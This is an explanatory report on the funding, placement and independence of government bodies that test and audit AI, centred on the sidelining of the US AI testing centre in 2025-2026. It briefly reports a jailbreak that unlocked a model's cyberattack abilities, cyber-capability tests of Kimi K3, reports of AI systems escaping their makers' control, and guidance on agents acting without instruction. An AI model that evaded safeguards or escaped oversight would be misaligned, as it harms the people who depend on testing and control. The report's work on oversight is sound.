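# Budgets and independence of government bodies that evaluate and audit advanced technology

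## What these bodies do and what independence means

Governments fund, buy and promote advanced technology, yet few ministers or legislators can judge for themselves whether a new system works or how dangerous it is. The companies that build it know more, but they profit from selling it. Over the past century, governments have therefore set up public bodies of specialists to test technologies, check claims about them or watch for threats. Most of these bodies cannot forbid anything, so they have influence only if they do competent work and people in authority hear the results. That depends on who funds them, appoints their heads, chooses their questions and decides what they may publish.

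### Evaluation, audit and warning

An evaluation body tests a technology and reports what it can do and how safe it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests the most powerful AI models before companies release them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its American counterpart is a unit of the Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023 (the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, then CAISSI), so this report calls it "the US centre" to avoid confusion.

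An audit body checks whether an organisation's claims, spending or conduct match the rules or the facts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this for Congress. Congress founded it in 1921, and its investigators may look into "all matters related to the receipt, disbursement, and use of public money" (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). In July 2026, for example, GAO reported on the Technology Modernization Fund, which uses federal money to replace old government computer systems. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* draws on that report for how much Congress had put into the fund and taken back, and for the terms on which agencies must repay what they receive.

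A warning body assesses threats for decision-makers and has no power to act on them. Intelligence offices are the model. A new British centre comes close. The Budget of October 2026 set aside £70 million for it to help the country understand and reduce its exposure to cyberattack, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. It will sit inside the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's technical authority on computer security. Because its job includes reducing exposure, it is not purely a warning body, and few bodies are. The US centre is also a hybrid. Its 2027 budget request covers tests of commercial AI systems, which is evaluation, and studies of Chinese models and general AI progress, which is closer to warning.

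Unlike regulators, these bodies cannot force anyone to act on their findings. A regulator can refuse a licence, impose a fine or order a product off the market. When the US government blocked Anthropic's AI models Mythos and Fable in 2026, the Commerce Department formally made the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the US centre, which sits inside that department, seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but that its findings apparently had little influence on the outcome. It also reports that nobody in government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. AISI has no regulatory powers either. Even GAO, which is a century old, can only persuade, because neither the executive branch nor the courts treat its legal opinions as binding.

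### Why the funder has a conflict of interest

The findings of such a body often embarrass the people who fund and direct it. In one mild example, GAO, which works for Congress, reported that Congress had given the Technology Modernization Fund $50 million in fiscal year 2023 and taken back $100 million the next year.

With AI the conflict goes deeper, because the governments that pay for the tests also want the industry to grow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out the 2027 request for the US centre from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists speeding up AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI as the first purpose, and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats as the second. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent until July 2026, announced AISI's new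 name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, whose title contains the same two aims. The aims are compatible as long as the tests go well, but a minister who has promised growth from AI has much less reason to welcome a finding that the leading domestic model helps attackers.

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees got their advice on scientific programmes from the scientists who had devised them and would spend the money. His complaint was part of the case for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 so that it would no longer have to rely on the executive branch for technical advice.

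OTA's history also supplies the opposing argument, that a body nobody controls can become biased, wasteful or irrelevant. Critics said that OTA's reports came too slowly for the pace of legislation and cost too much, that some showed bias, that the office answered to a narrow group in Congress, and that other agencies already did the same work. Many others found the reports balanced and authoritative. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records both views and does not choose between them. But OTA faced these charges even though a board of members from both parties and both chambers oversaw it, so political supervision does not guarantee that a body will avoid them.

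The argument also does not show that a funder should keep every power it can. Elected officials can reasonably decide in advance what a body is for and how much it may spend, and can check afterwards that it spent the money honestly. The danger is in using those powers to respond to a particular finding, for example by cutting the budget after an awkward report or replacing the director after an awkward test result. Cases are hard to judge when an outsider cannot tell whether officials are exercising ordinary oversight or responding to a finding.

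### Four kinds of independence

The word "independent" covers at least four separate freedoms, and a body can have some of them without the others. The term is therefore not much use until it is clear what the body is free to decide.

Financial independence means that people who dislike a body's findings cannot easily shrink its budget, delay it or attach conditions. Bodies that lose this independence seldom have their budgets cut to zero. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that the statement explaining Congress's fiscal year 2026 spending law set "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the US centre. Unlike the $55 million minimum, the $10 million is a maximum, so officials could spend well below it and still comply.

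Independence of leadership concerns who appoints the head and who can remove them. The clearest loss is a dismissal, such as the White House's removal of the US centre's new director four days into the job in April 2026. Independence can also weaken without a dismissal, since an acting head who hopes for the permanent post has reasons to please whoever makes the appointment, and a vacancy leaves nobody with the standing to object.

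Independence of method is the freedom to choose what to test and how. It is the hardest of the four to define, because somebody has to set the remit, and in a democracy that is normally a minister. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed AISI, and his department announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. This looks like a minister setting priorities. Officials would be interfering with the method if they told the testers which company's model to leave alone or what score counted as a pass. The distinction is imperfect, though, because a minister can also prevent embarrassing results on a subject by ruling it out in advance.

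Independence of voice is the freedom to publish. A body loses it when officials withhold its reports from the public or edit them. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, although the testing continued. Publication also partly addresses the worry about uncontrolled bodies, because outsiders can check the reports for bias and error. They can see, too, whether the government acted on them.

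### How the money arrives

US law separates authorising an agency from funding it. An authorisation creates or continues an agency or programme, sets out its duties and may name a sum for it, but provides no funds. An appropriation allows an agency to commit Treasury money for a stated purpose, usually within one year. The Constitution requires appropriations, while the practice of passing an authorisation first comes from House rules dating from 1837 and Senate rules dating from 1850.

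Authorisations and appropriations are separate laws. Saturno explains that Congress may authorise a programme and then fund it at a lower level or not at all, even if the authorisation specifies "not less than" a certain amount. The agency keeps its legal duties, but its managers may not use money meant for other purposes to carry them out. Congress also sometimes funds things it never authorised, and the appropriation then provides the legal authority.

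The US centre has been funded through appropriations, without a statute of its own. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, but appropriators would still decide each year how much the centre receives. The centre had received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, and the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said at a hearing in July that it needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

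The annual US budget cycle starts more than a year before anyone spends the money. A unit such as the US centre argues for its budget inside its parent agency. The agency sends a request to its department, which sends one to the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget staff. Any of them can reduce the figure before Congress sees it. By law the President should send the full request to Congress by the first Monday in February, but it often comes late. Then, according to *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), twelve subcommittees in each chamber hold hearings and draft one spending bill apiece. The full committees amend the bills, each chamber votes, the two chambers settle their differences, and the President signs. The committees also write reports explaining how they want agencies to use the money. Agencies tend to follow these instructions, which are not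 law unless Congress writes them into the act.

The fiscal year begins on 1 October. If Congress has not passed its spending bills by then, it must pass a stopgap law, called a continuing resolution, or the agencies without funding shut down.

Anyone following a body's budget needs to know which stage a number comes from. For 2026 the President requested $831.9 million for NIST, and Congress enacted $1,847.1 million. However, $663.2 million of the enacted total was for outside projects chosen by individual legislators, and the money for NIST's own research fell by about $13 million. Enacted money may also not be available right away. Congress passed the law in January 2026 and wanted agencies' spending plans within 45 days. In a March edition of their update, Gates and Szakal list NIST's plan as under review in the executive branch, when nearly half the fiscal year had passed.

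The 2027 budget is an example of how this affects a small office. The President's request would raise the US centre's funding from $11 million (NIST's own figure, slightly above FedScoop's) to $28 million, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes overall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. No spending law was in place when the year began on 1 October 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill (2026) is dated 12 November, and agencies are running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes the funding levels as unsettled. So two months into the year, the centre's managers cannot know whether they have $11 million or $28 million. They also have to recruit specialists who could earn far more in industry, which would be difficult even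 with a settled budget.

The British government plans further ahead, setting each department's spending limits for several years at a spending review, after negotiations between ministers and the Treasury. Members of Parliament can question the Chancellor about the result but do not vote on it (Fox, 2025, *What role does Parliament play in the Spending Review?*). The June 2025 review covered day-to-day spending up to 2028-29 and investment up to 2029-30.

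Parliament still grants the actual money one year at a time. The practice dates from the 1688-89 settlement, when Parliament legalised a standing army but funded it for only twelve months, according to the Hansard Society's *How does Parliament approve Government spending?*. Around February the Commons approves roughly 45% of each department's budget, so that departments have money when the financial year starts in April. The government asks for the rest in the Main Estimates in late spring or early summer, and a Supply and Appropriation Act makes the spending legal.

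This gave AISI a visible four-year plan. DSIT (2025) allotted it £66 million for 2025-26 and then £60 million a year to 2029-30, enough "to maintain current operations". A director can plan hiring and contracts around such figures, which the head of the US centre cannot do. But under the plan AISI's budget would fall by 9% in the first year and then lose value to inflation, while the systems it tests were improving quickly. The department also described its figures only as a guide. The Budget of October 2026 added £120 million, equal to half the four-year allotment. Ministers could make cuts that large too, and the government has committed to a new spending review at least every two years.

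A spending plan does not guarantee that a body will stay in the same department. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

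### Open attack and structural neglect

In an open attack on a body, a legislature abolishes it, or a president or minister sacks its head. The attack has a date and a responsible person, and often involves a public argument. Structural neglect is an ongoing condition in which the body still exists in law but lacks the money, leadership, access or audience that its task needs. Transformer describes the US centre in these terms, as an office that "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined".

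Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the statute that created it, so the office still exists in law, with no staff.

Neglecting an evaluation or audit body is an easier way to silence it than attacking it. Neglect requires no vote to abolish the body, and each step has an ordinary explanation. A flat budget can be explained by most budgets being flat, a vacant post by slow recruitment, and an unpublished report by pending clearance. American budget law leaves room for this because an agency can still be legally required to perform duties that Congress has not funded. Saturno notes that Congress may even withhold funds deliberately to stop an agency from carrying out those duties.

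But a body can be underfunded without anyone opposing it. The US centre's three years at $10 million could reflect hostility, inattention or uncertainty about what it needed, and there is some evidence of uncertainty. When Obernolte's committee took up his bill, he proposed raising the figure to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Both wanted the centre to have more money, but the bill left the committee with $20 million for it.

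## How the US centre for testing AI was sidelined

Between April and November 2026, the US centre lost two directors, much of its freedom to publish and any clear part in the government's largest decisions about AI. Public documents establish some of this, but much of the rest comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. Several later accounts, including letters from members of Congress, repeat the same few news reports.

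### The first renaming

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, and leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the institute took no part in that year's AI summit in Paris. By late May officials were preparing a new name. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), an early draft of the press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged, and the planned name kept the word "safety".

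Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

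When the centre was renamed, FedScoop judged that its main role was more or less the same, and this remained true for ten months. In September 2025, for example, the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found shortcomings and security risks. The new name by itself is therefore weak evidence of neglect.

Lutnick also made significant changes to the centre's duties. He told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which made it an advocate for the companies whose products it tests. He also put it in charge of "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that could threaten national security. That wording did the centre no harm in 2025, but it left the centre with a weak claim to the most important tests if the government classified them, as it did a year later.

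### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Within days it picked Chris Fall instead, who had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce spokesman confirmed Fall's selection and praised his "scientific leadership". A department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

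Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell's article says Burns was still in "onboarding" when the department chose Fall. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job. MeriTalk, summarising the Washington Post, reports that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The difference matters a little, because dismissing a serving director over a former employer looks much more like interference than dropping a candidate before the paperwork is finished, which any employer may do. No statute governed the post, so officials did not have to explain the decision in either case.

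The account of the motive comes from unnamed sources, but the circumstances make it plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". It was also reasonable to hesitate over Burns, since a government might not want a company's recent employee judging that company's products. But the department did not give that reason, and a rule keeping Burns away from Anthropic's models could have dealt with much of the problem.

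### The halt in publication

On 1 May 2026 the centre published its evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and did not explain why. Transformer does not report that the agreements ended. At the end of May a related body, NIST's AI Safety Consortium, also dropped "safety" from its name. NIST said the change reflected "newly expanded goals", including AI adoption (The National, 2026).

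On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) describes the parts that affected the centre. The order told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. The same agencies would decide which models the process covered, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd's summary mentions no role for the Commerce Department.

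A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. They acted amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", without confirming or denying the pause.

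Budd's letter of 26 June and a later letter from a House Democrat rely on the Journal's report. They show that both parties were concerned, but they add no new evidence that the halt happened. The centre's own output is a better check. As of 5 December 2026, NIST's list of AI news contained one model assessment from after the halt and none of a new model from an American company.

That one assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was released on 23 July and shows that the halt was selective. It concerned Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers asked the model to attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 real software flaws to exploit. It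 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The security argument for the halt has some force, because a report on how to get round the safeguards of an unreleased American model could help attackers. The government had less to protect with Kimi K3, because Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. But the Kimi assessment also shows that testers can publish useful scores without explaining how to carry out an attack. Budd accepted the administration's security aims and asked it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", partly because the earlier reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

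### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive security work. A letter signed by Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's employees, could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

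The finding that led to this came from companies. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other firms testing Fable found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a possible, limited way around the safeguards) did not justify recalling a commercial product. A cybersecurity executive who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that it was not geared toward offensive purposes.

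The dispute was therefore about how dangerous the workaround was, and the government already employed people to answer such questions. According to Transformer, the centre's small staff is widely thought to include some of the best technical talent in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. The staff had apparently tested one of the models before the ban, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Yet none of the seven officials Politico named as weighing in on the government's first response came from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

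The centre had a larger part in ending the ban. Anthropic trained new classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) and said they stopped the reported techniques 99.9% of the time. The centre's staff stress-tested the classifiers, according to CyberScoop. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to some "trusted" American organisations in late June and lifted the controls altogether on 30 June.

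It is hard to tell how much the centre's tests contributed. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office. Transformer attributes the reopening to pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Both explanations could be true, since good test results would have made it easier for Bessent and Wiles to argue for reopening. But Transformer mainly describes rival advisers competing for influence over the president, and gives the tests a minor role.

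Anthropic also said that the centre's researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Cybersecurity Dive. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the ban. Either senior officials overruled the testers, or the testers meant something narrower than Anthropic's statement suggests. Without a published assessment from the centre, outsiders cannot tell which, and have to rely on the tested company's account of the findings.

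There is less detail on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government asked OpenAI to limit the new model to vetted partners, and later approved a wider release. Transformer reports that the centre was only peripherally involved in both decisions. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable offer a small independent check. Both companies list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI found, and none from the US centre. This could reflect confidentiality or the companies' choices about whom to credit, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the centre's work.

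### A vacancy and questions from Congress

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Mitchell (2026), in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, cites two unnamed sources for the resignation and gives no reason for it. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as the centre's acting director.

On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to provide, by 1 September, specific justifications for the changes of leadership, the deleted web pages and the blocked reports (Khanna, 2026). Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. Mitchell and MeriTalk both report that Fall resigned, and the letter does not adequately support Khanna's claim about Fall.

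Khanna's comparison of the centre's output with the administration's own instructions was better supported. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed the centre to study Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna cited press reports that the centre's latest evaluations omitted this subject. The Kimi K3 assessment is consistent with those reports because it covers only cyberattack abilities, though it was described as preliminary.

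### The second renaming and the move towards the White House

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump invited the heads of the largest AI companies to the White House. They signed a one-page voluntary accord committing their companies to internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their own boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. None of these safeguards is a government test. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, later asked what role government testing would play if the companies set up their own evaluations and hired outside firms.

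On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order applied across the executive branch, so this second renaming is not evidence of how officials regarded the centre. The new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is better evidence. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge, with other leaders from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, but nobody from the Commerce Department.

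On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials of the centre would move to the White House. The Information cited a White House official, who said the three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a wish to have the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

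The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published on 8 November, cites two former officials, also unnamed, who said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two stories differ in detail, but their sources appear to be separate and had different reasons to talk, so the reporting line has probably shifted, though it is unclear how far. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre and instead issued a statement about American leadership.

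Some people told the Associated Press that moving the centre closer to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give this view some support, since the people deciding about Mythos and Fable had the president's attention and the testers did not. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer says AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart. The President's 2027 request would more than double the American centre's budget. Transformer also mentions reports that the centre would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary testing standards the White House was working on.

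Critics worry that officials close to the president could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes, and Cairncross's position gives them concrete grounds for concern. If the Journal and The Information are both right, the centre's senior staff are to report to one of the men who stopped its reports. If Cairncross and Kratsios accepted Lutnick's invitation in April, the White House was already helping to manage the centre in the months when it lost its influence. In Britain, AISI is close to the prime minister, and its findings still appear in the companies' published documents. The American arrangement would bring the testers closer to the president, while the public still sees very little of their work.

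The centre still publishes advice on how to test AI models and manage them safely, but it now publishes few results of its own. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. By early December it was also seeking comments, until 22 February 2027, on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

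### Warning signs, in the order they appeared

The following signs could appear at any evaluation, audit or warning body. The dates are those of the US centre.

1. The body is missing from international meetings on its own subject (early 2025). There may be an innocent explanation, so this is only a reason to look further.
2. Ministers add promoting or defending the industry to its duties (June 2025). Compare the old and new lists of duties, because a change of name can mean very little.
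3. Officials replace its head within days and offer no specific reason (April 2026).
4. Records of its agreements disappear from a public website without explanation (May 2026). Archived copies make this easy to check.
5. A formal order gives other offices work that the body already does (early June 2026). Find out who now has the power to release the results.
6. Reports stop on some subjects and continue on others (June 2026). Sort everything the body has published by subject and date, and look for the gaps.
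7. Senior officials take a major decision in its field on somebody else's evidence (June 2026).
8. The company under test becomes the only public source for what the testers found (June 2026).
9. The post of director falls vacant and goes to an acting head who already has another full-time job (July 2026).
10. Senior staff begin to answer to a political office under an arrangement that nobody has published (October 2026).
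11. Officials respond to specific questions about the body with general statements of policy (June 2026, and again in November).

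## Choosing where the body sits and whom it reports to

In 2025 and 2026 officials renamed the US centre, changed its duties, replaced its heads and gave part of its work to other agencies, all without a vote in Congress. They could do this because the centre was set up by administrative decision inside a department. A body's place in government determines who can make such changes to it and how soon its findings reach somebody who can use them. A designer usually has to trade protection from interference against speed, since officials close enough to read every finding are also close enough to interfere.

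### The intelligence debate about distance

American intelligence officers have argued over this trade-off since the 1940s. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who worked in wartime intelligence and later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wrote in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) that analysts needed enough contact with policy-makers to learn which questions mattered. But he warned that analysts who join a policy team take on its commitments, and then find it hard to report that the policy is failing. He therefore wanted them in separate organisations with their own superiors.

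Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate from 1982 and the whole agency from 1991, worried more about analysts being too distant from policy-makers. In speeches and articles in the 1980s, he argued that such analysts do not know what is under negotiation or when a decision is due, so their papers arrive late or answer questions nobody asked, and busy officials stop reading them.

History gives both men some support. President Nixon's White House placed little value on the estimates from Kent's old office, and in 1973 the CIA's director, William Colby, abolished it and appointed individual specialists to deal with policy-makers more directly. On the other side, when the Senate was considering Gates for director in 1991, former analysts testified that he had slanted work on the Soviet Union to suit his superiors. Gates denied it and the Senate confirmed him. In 2005 the presidential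 commission on the Iraq weapons failure reported no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgments. But it found that they had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage scepticism, so Kent's problem can arise without anybody giving an improper order.

Kent and Gates both wanted contact and honest judgment, and they differed mainly over which failure was more common. Gates's position looks stronger for an evaluation body than for intelligence. An analyst can slant an estimate of Soviet intentions without noticing. It is harder to slant a report of where an AI model stalled in a simulated attack, because another laboratory can repeat the test. Testers can therefore work closer to ministers than Kent's analysts could, provided they publish enough for others to check. But their choice of what to test and the one-page summary that the minister reads are as easy to slant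 as any estimate.

### Six possible homes

One option is to put the body in a standards agency. The US centre sits in NIST, which specialises in measurement. NIST cannot punish companies, so they have less reason to refuse it access. The drawback is the centre's low rank. Its head answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, and in June 2026 the people deciding about Anthropic's models were mostly above or outside that chain. The host agency's specialism can also narrow the body's work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the centre should focus on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

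Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's main mission is economic growth. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while the War Department has expertise in military use and the State Department in diplomacy. But each move would bring a new conflict. The War Department, for example, buys AI, and its secretary has declared one of the main companies being tested a supply chain risk.

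An evaluation body can sit inside a ministry, as AISI did in DSIT, the British technology ministry, from 2023 until July 2026. A ministry gives the body a minister who can speak for it in cabinet, and more staff and money than a small agency could get. But the body also takes on the ministry's aims and is affected when the ministry is reorganised or abolished. When Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, AISI had to move although nobody had complained about its work. Raconteur cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity.

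AISI now sits in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. At the same time, the Cabinet Office announced that it would take over AI strategy and AI adoption across the civil service, so AISI's new parent department promotes AI much as the old one did. A new AI Taskforce, whose job is to seize AI's opportunities for growth, sits even closer to the prime minister.

The benefit showed within months. At the end of November 2026 AISI briefed Prime Minister Burnham by letter on the growing risks. He asked AISI to publish the letter, warned a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The letter was not the only cause. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, gives joint credit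 to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. A prime minister who disliked the letter's contents need not have asked AISI to publish it.

A body can also be close to the centre of government through a person, without being moved. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to the AI Taskforce, and the Cabinet Office promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course" (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Nothing requires the next adviser to come from AISI. Money probably explains some of AISI's influence too. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times that of the US centre and its staff at more than three times.

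An evaluation body can sit inside a regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in early 2024 inside its department for digital policy. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, and require a company to change or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set these enforcement powers to start on 2 August 2026. Refusing the AI Office's testers therefore risks a fine, whereas refusing AISI or the US centre breaks no law. But companies have reason to send such an office their lawyers and tell it no more than they must. The AI Office also has a duty to support European AI, and it answers to politically appointed commissioners. Under the act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to serious risks,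 which makes them a little harder to overlook.

**The legislature.** GAO works for Congress, so the officials it audits cannot rewrite its reports or fire its head. But because it is outside the executive branch, officials there can more easily deny it access. In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of an energy policy task force, and a federal judge dismissed the case because GAO's head had no standing to bring it. A legislative body would find it even harder to get access to a private company's unreleased AI model. It also depends on the goodwill of the majority party. OTA closed in 1995 after a new majority in Congress cut its funding.

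A standalone statutory agency has no parent ministry to protect or please, but it also has no minister to argue for its budget, and a new one needs a vote in the legislature before it can begin work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, was created inside the Department of Transportation in 1967. In 1974 Congress passed a law making the board fully independent, reasoning that investigators must be free to criticise the department that regulates airlines and railways.

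| Home | Instance | Who can move or close it | Power over others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency | The US centre, in NIST | The Commerce Secretary | None |
| Ministry | AISI, in DSIT until July 2026 | Ministers | None |
| Beside the head of government | AISI, in the Cabinet Office since July 2026 | The prime minister | None |
| Regulator | The EU AI Office | The Commission can reorganise it, but EU law preserves the duties | The Commission can demand access, order changes and impose fines |
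| Legislature | GAO | Congress, by statute | Can inspect agencies' records, with gaps |
| Standalone statutory agency | The NTSB | Congress, by statute | Can compel evidence but not changes |

### Reporting to both minister and legislature

Some American bodies sit inside a department and also report to Congress. This arrangement, called dual reporting, is meant to give a body Gates's access and some of Kent's protection. The department's head hears the findings early and knows that Congress will hear them too.

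Inspectors general, the most common example, are audit bodies inside federal agencies. Congress set common rules for them in the Inspector General Act of 1978. An inspector general works under the general supervision of the agency's head, but with narrow exceptions the head may not stop an audit or investigation. The inspector general writes a report twice a year, and the head must send it to Congress within 30 days. The head may attach comments but may not alter the text. If the inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the head must send that report to Congress within seven days.

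The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is a closer model for a body that tests AI, because the director's office judges whether new weapons work under realistic combat conditions. Congress created the post in 1983, when many members distrusted the armed services' tests of weapons the services wanted to buy. By statute the director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, with nobody in between reviewing or approving the report, and sends an annual report to the Secretary and Congress at the same time. The director must also approve the test plans for major weapons. The Secretary can still buy a weapon that performed badly, but the Pentagon may not move a major weapon into full production until the director has reported on its tests and the congressional defence committees have received the report.

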